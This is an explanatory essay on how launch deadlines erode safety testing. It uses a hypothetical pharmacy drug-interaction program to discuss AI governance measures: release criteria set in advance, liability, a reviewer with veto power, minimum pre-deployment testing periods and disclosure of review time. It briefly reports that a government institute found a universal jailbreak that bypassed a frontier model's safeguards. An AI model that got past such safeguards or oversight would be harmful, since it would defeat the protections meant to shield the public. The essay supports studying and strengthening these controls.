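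The company could also bring in a reviewer who isn't working toward the launch date, such as a pharmacist from another department whose bonus doesn't depend on launching on 1 May. She should read the logs before the team's summary. Research on inattentional blindness gives some reason to expect that a person with a different purpose will notice different things. However, the studies of radiologists and surgeons did not compare reviewers with and without a launch date.

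It may also help to ask the test lead what she would do with unlimited time. She might say she would find the cause of the warfarin miss and run the program silently alongside pharmacists for two months. The head of product would then see which tests the launch date had ruled out. The test lead's answer is only advice, and it depends on her thinking of the right tests. If her attention has narrowed, someone else should answer the question too.

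### Release criteria written before the first test

If the trouble comes from a badly set goal, the company can decide what counts as safe enough before anyone knows the results. In January, the pharmacy team could have written that it would not release the program if it had missed a deadly drug combination and nobody could explain why, or if any flag took more than five seconds to appear. Nobody would then have needed to argue on 22 April about whether 499 out of 500 was a pass.

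Suppose the team could defend any of four pass marks, and a faulty program has a 30% chance of meeting each one. If the team chooses a pass mark before seeing the scores, the program has a 30% chance of passing. Choosing afterwards could raise that to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if the four are independent. Pass marks for the same results usually overlap, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 30%.

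Few AI companies have written criteria this precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, although a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. A pharmacy company with the same gap would have a pass mark for missed combinations but no plan for finding problems like the late flags.

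Field studies show that specific safety goals can improve behaviour that an observer can count, as they did in the bakery. The evidence for release criteria comes only from individual cases, such as OpenAI's pause on Astra, and OpenAI might have paused even without a written definition.

Managers can also rewrite criteria when a product is about to fail them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. Some late changes are sensible, such as no longer requiring 500 out of 500 when one of the test prescriptions contains a typing error. The pharmacy company could have someone outside the team approve any change made after testing starts, and show the people at the release gate the results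 under both the old and new criteria. A change that only makes the standard more convenient can wait for the next product.

### Making it expensive to ignore a known risk

Criteria won't stop managers who understand the risk and would rather break them than miss the date. On the trade-off view, the remedy is to make the company bear more of the harm. In the stopping-rule example, that was enough to make the company test before shipping.

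However, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the pharmacy company is liable for the whole $100m but has only $30m. To its owners, the first week of testing is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × $30m = $1.8m, less than the $4m it costs, so they ship at once. Insurance could help if the insurer charged less for a better-tested product.

Fines have a similar limit. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published safety policy. The pharmacy company loses $4 million for every week of delay, so it would rather pay a fine of that size than wait. Fining a company for breaking its own policy also gives it a reason to keep the policy vague.

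In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for US legislation on advanced AI, including compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. He thinks AI companies that fail to take reasonable care should remain liable even if they have complied with the new rules, but he does not think liability is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability leaves companies' incentives out of line with safety. No one has yet directly tested whether liability makes AI companies test for longer, though the European Union's new product liability rules may provide an opportunity.

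Amodei would also let the government block releases, and some training and internal use, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. An outside body that can only test models has less influence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI offered a version of the model to the public, and Transformer argues that outsiders don't know whether that version's safeguards are good enough.

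The longest record of outside approval comes from drug regulation, and it suggests that deadlines can affect outside regulators too. The FDA can refuse any drug and earns nothing from its sales, yet the drugs it approved close to its own deadlines had more safety problems than the others it approved. If the pharmacy program needed a regulator's approval, the regulator could not be bound by the 1 May deadline or by a similar deadline of its own.

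### Someone who can say no, and weeks to spare

An organization that has come to treat faults as normal needs someone who still applies the original standard. The pharmacy company could give its chief pharmacist the power to stop a release, have her report to the board instead of the head of product, and avoid tying her pay to sales. She would also need her own access to the program, or she would see only what the team chose to show her.

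No experiment has compared companies that do and don't have such a person. The case for having one rests mainly on accidents such as the loss of Columbia, when NASA's headquarters safety office lacked direct authority. Most AI companies don't describe anything similar in their policies. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. These scores are based on what companies have published, so some companies' actual arrangements may be stronger or weaker.

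The chief pharmacist's standards could gradually slip along with everyone else's. If she accepts ten clean repeats for one product, refusing them for the next will seem arbitrary. She should therefore compare each exception with the written standard from the first product, not just with the previous exception. It would be hard to judge whether she was doing her job from the number of launches she had stopped. If she had stopped none in five years, the products might have been good, the teams might have fixed problems because they knew she would check, or her approval might have become a formality.

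Spare time in the schedule makes it easier for her to say no. The warfarin investigation takes two to three weeks, so there would be time for it if the schedule had three free weeks after the last planned test. The company would have to reserve those weeks for investigating unexplained results. Otherwise, the programmers' two-week overrun would have used up most of them in March.

There is little evidence on the effects of spare time, and some of it conflicts. Robert Austin's model predicts that looser deadlines make each shortcut more tempting. But in the programming experiment that tested the model, students took the most shortcuts in total when nearly all the deadlines were impossible to meet.

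### A minimum test period for new AI models

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to test a new AI model for a fixed minimum period before their own staff can use it for other work. A check just before public release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse a model inside the company, or thieves could steal it, before its release.

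Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Under the proposal, a company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version) of each checkpoint it wanted to use. For the next 10 calendar days, it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. The wait might later rise to 90 days, since some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups. Blocking training as well, annawang argues, would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

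The rule would apply once a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. If "substantially" meant 10%, a company that improved its model by 3% at a time would have to wait again at the fourth step, when the total improvement reached about 13%.

Ten calendar days contain at most eight working days, enough for 2,000 runs at 250 a day. Testers would still have a 14% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. With 90 days, that chance would be close to zero. Because the rule allows testing from the first day, it would not stop harm done during the tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

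A minimum testing period can also become the maximum. If five companies test for 5 days and another five test for 30, a minimum of 10 days would double the time at the first five. But if the others took it as permission to stop at 10, the average across all ten would fall from 17.5 days to 10. A minimum may do little to shorten outside evaluations of AI models, though. Among the recent models covered in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented test window. METR received access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. Those four weeks contained 20 business days, which is the minimum that the European code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

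A fixed waiting period also gives everyone a launch date to plan around. If the pharmacy program had to spend ten days in testing, the sales team would book its customers for the eleventh day, and a tester who needed more time would again be holding up the launch. Annawang's post mentions an alternative, a wait that lasts until the company meets some condition. The company could combine the two by requiring at least ten days and an explanation for every miss. This would protect the testers' time without the company promising that the program will be ready after ten days.

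Anthropic is already trying a narrower version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable, according to a commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Staff may use the model for other work from the start, and the quoted commitment doesn't specify what tests must take place in those 14 days. Häggström considers the period absurdly short, but Lifland thinks it would be useful practice. Amodei has said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he suggests that a law should start at 60 to 90 days.

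Companies will be tempted to shorten longer waits because these would slow them down. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate from a model of AI progress that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their title suggests that they consider this a small delay, which they attribute to researchers continuing to work with the previous AI model, but a few months might matter to a company in a close race with a rival.

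Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants companies to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Like any early release, this is better suited to a model whose mistakes people can reverse than to one that could help someone build a weapon.

Waiting can create hazards of its own. Two Netflix employees argue from experience in *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026) that freezing all of a company's software releases also delays bug fixes and security patches, and that the backlog then goes live all at once. If the pharmacy company found and fixed the warfarin fault in June, a ten-day wait would leave patients with the faulty version for ten more days. Annawang's proposal lets the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, to deal with a specific incident. Another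 body must then confirm or revoke the approval, which should make it harder for a company to call every late product an emergency.

### Reporting how long the safety team had to think

Testing a model before launch is of little use if nobody has time to consider the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard for the reports that AI companies publish about tests of chemical and biological dangers. They developed it partly because people often conduct and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. One criterion is that a report should state how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before it deployed the model.

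The pharmacy team's summary would then have to include a line such as "The test lead had one afternoon to interpret these results." The head of product might hesitate over that line on 30 April, and customers who saw it later could ask for more time before the next release. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on Friday 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model the following Thursday. That left three full working days to consider the results.

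McCaslin and colleagues do not report a test of whether disclosure leads companies to allow more time. A company could also easily inflate the figure by counting from when the first results arrived, even if the most worrying one came on the last evening, or by including days when the safety team was busy with another model. Reporting the time between the last important result and the decision, and how many people spent that time on the results, would be more informative. Disclosure might also make a short review look normal if every company reported, for example, three days.

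Two other criteria in the standard make the time figure more useful. Reports should describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. They should also say what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong and whether the company had registered this in advance. A company that had three days, recorded no disagreement and had no such evidence in mind probably didn't use the time to question its conclusion. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test and a hasty decision. Readers who see the report on launch day can also influence only the next release.

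### A second look at rushed approvals

A regulator can also allow the rush and check the decisions afterwards. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead. The pharmacy company could do the same by approving its program on 30 April but not selling it until a different reviewer had reviewed the file in mid-May.

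Cohen and colleagues propose the holding tank but don't test it. They did find a link between crowded Decembers and adverse reports, and December was especially crowded when regulators had approved relatively few drugs earlier in the year. A regulator could therefore see a rush coming and use the tank only in those years. The researchers value a life at $885,000, a low estimate, and put the loss from deaths linked to rushed reviews at roughly $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. If haste causes those deaths, even an expensive second review could be worth the money.

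A second review would also delay good drugs. Suppose 100 rushed drugs have serious problems at the corrected FDA rate of 15%, compared with 5% for other drugs. If haste caused the whole difference, ten of the 15 problems were avoidable, and a second review that caught half of those would prevent five. If the review took a month, it would delay the 100 drugs by a total of 100 months, or 20 months for each serious problem prevented. That could be worthwhile for another painkiller but not for the first treatment of a fatal disease.

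The second review would help only if the reviewer actually reassessed the drug. A reviewer in January who knows that a colleague has already approved it may look for reasons to agree. The first reviewer may also take less care in December because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. The regulator could discourage both by choosing files for re-review at random after the December decisions and hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer.

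The tank could also move the rush instead of ending it. If the regulator scheduled all the second reviews for January, January would become as crowded as December. A reviewer who wanted to avoid the tank could also hurry a drug through in late November. Cohen and colleagues' other suggestion, a rule that spreads approvals evenly over the year, might prevent the December rush but could give reviewers a quota to meet every month.
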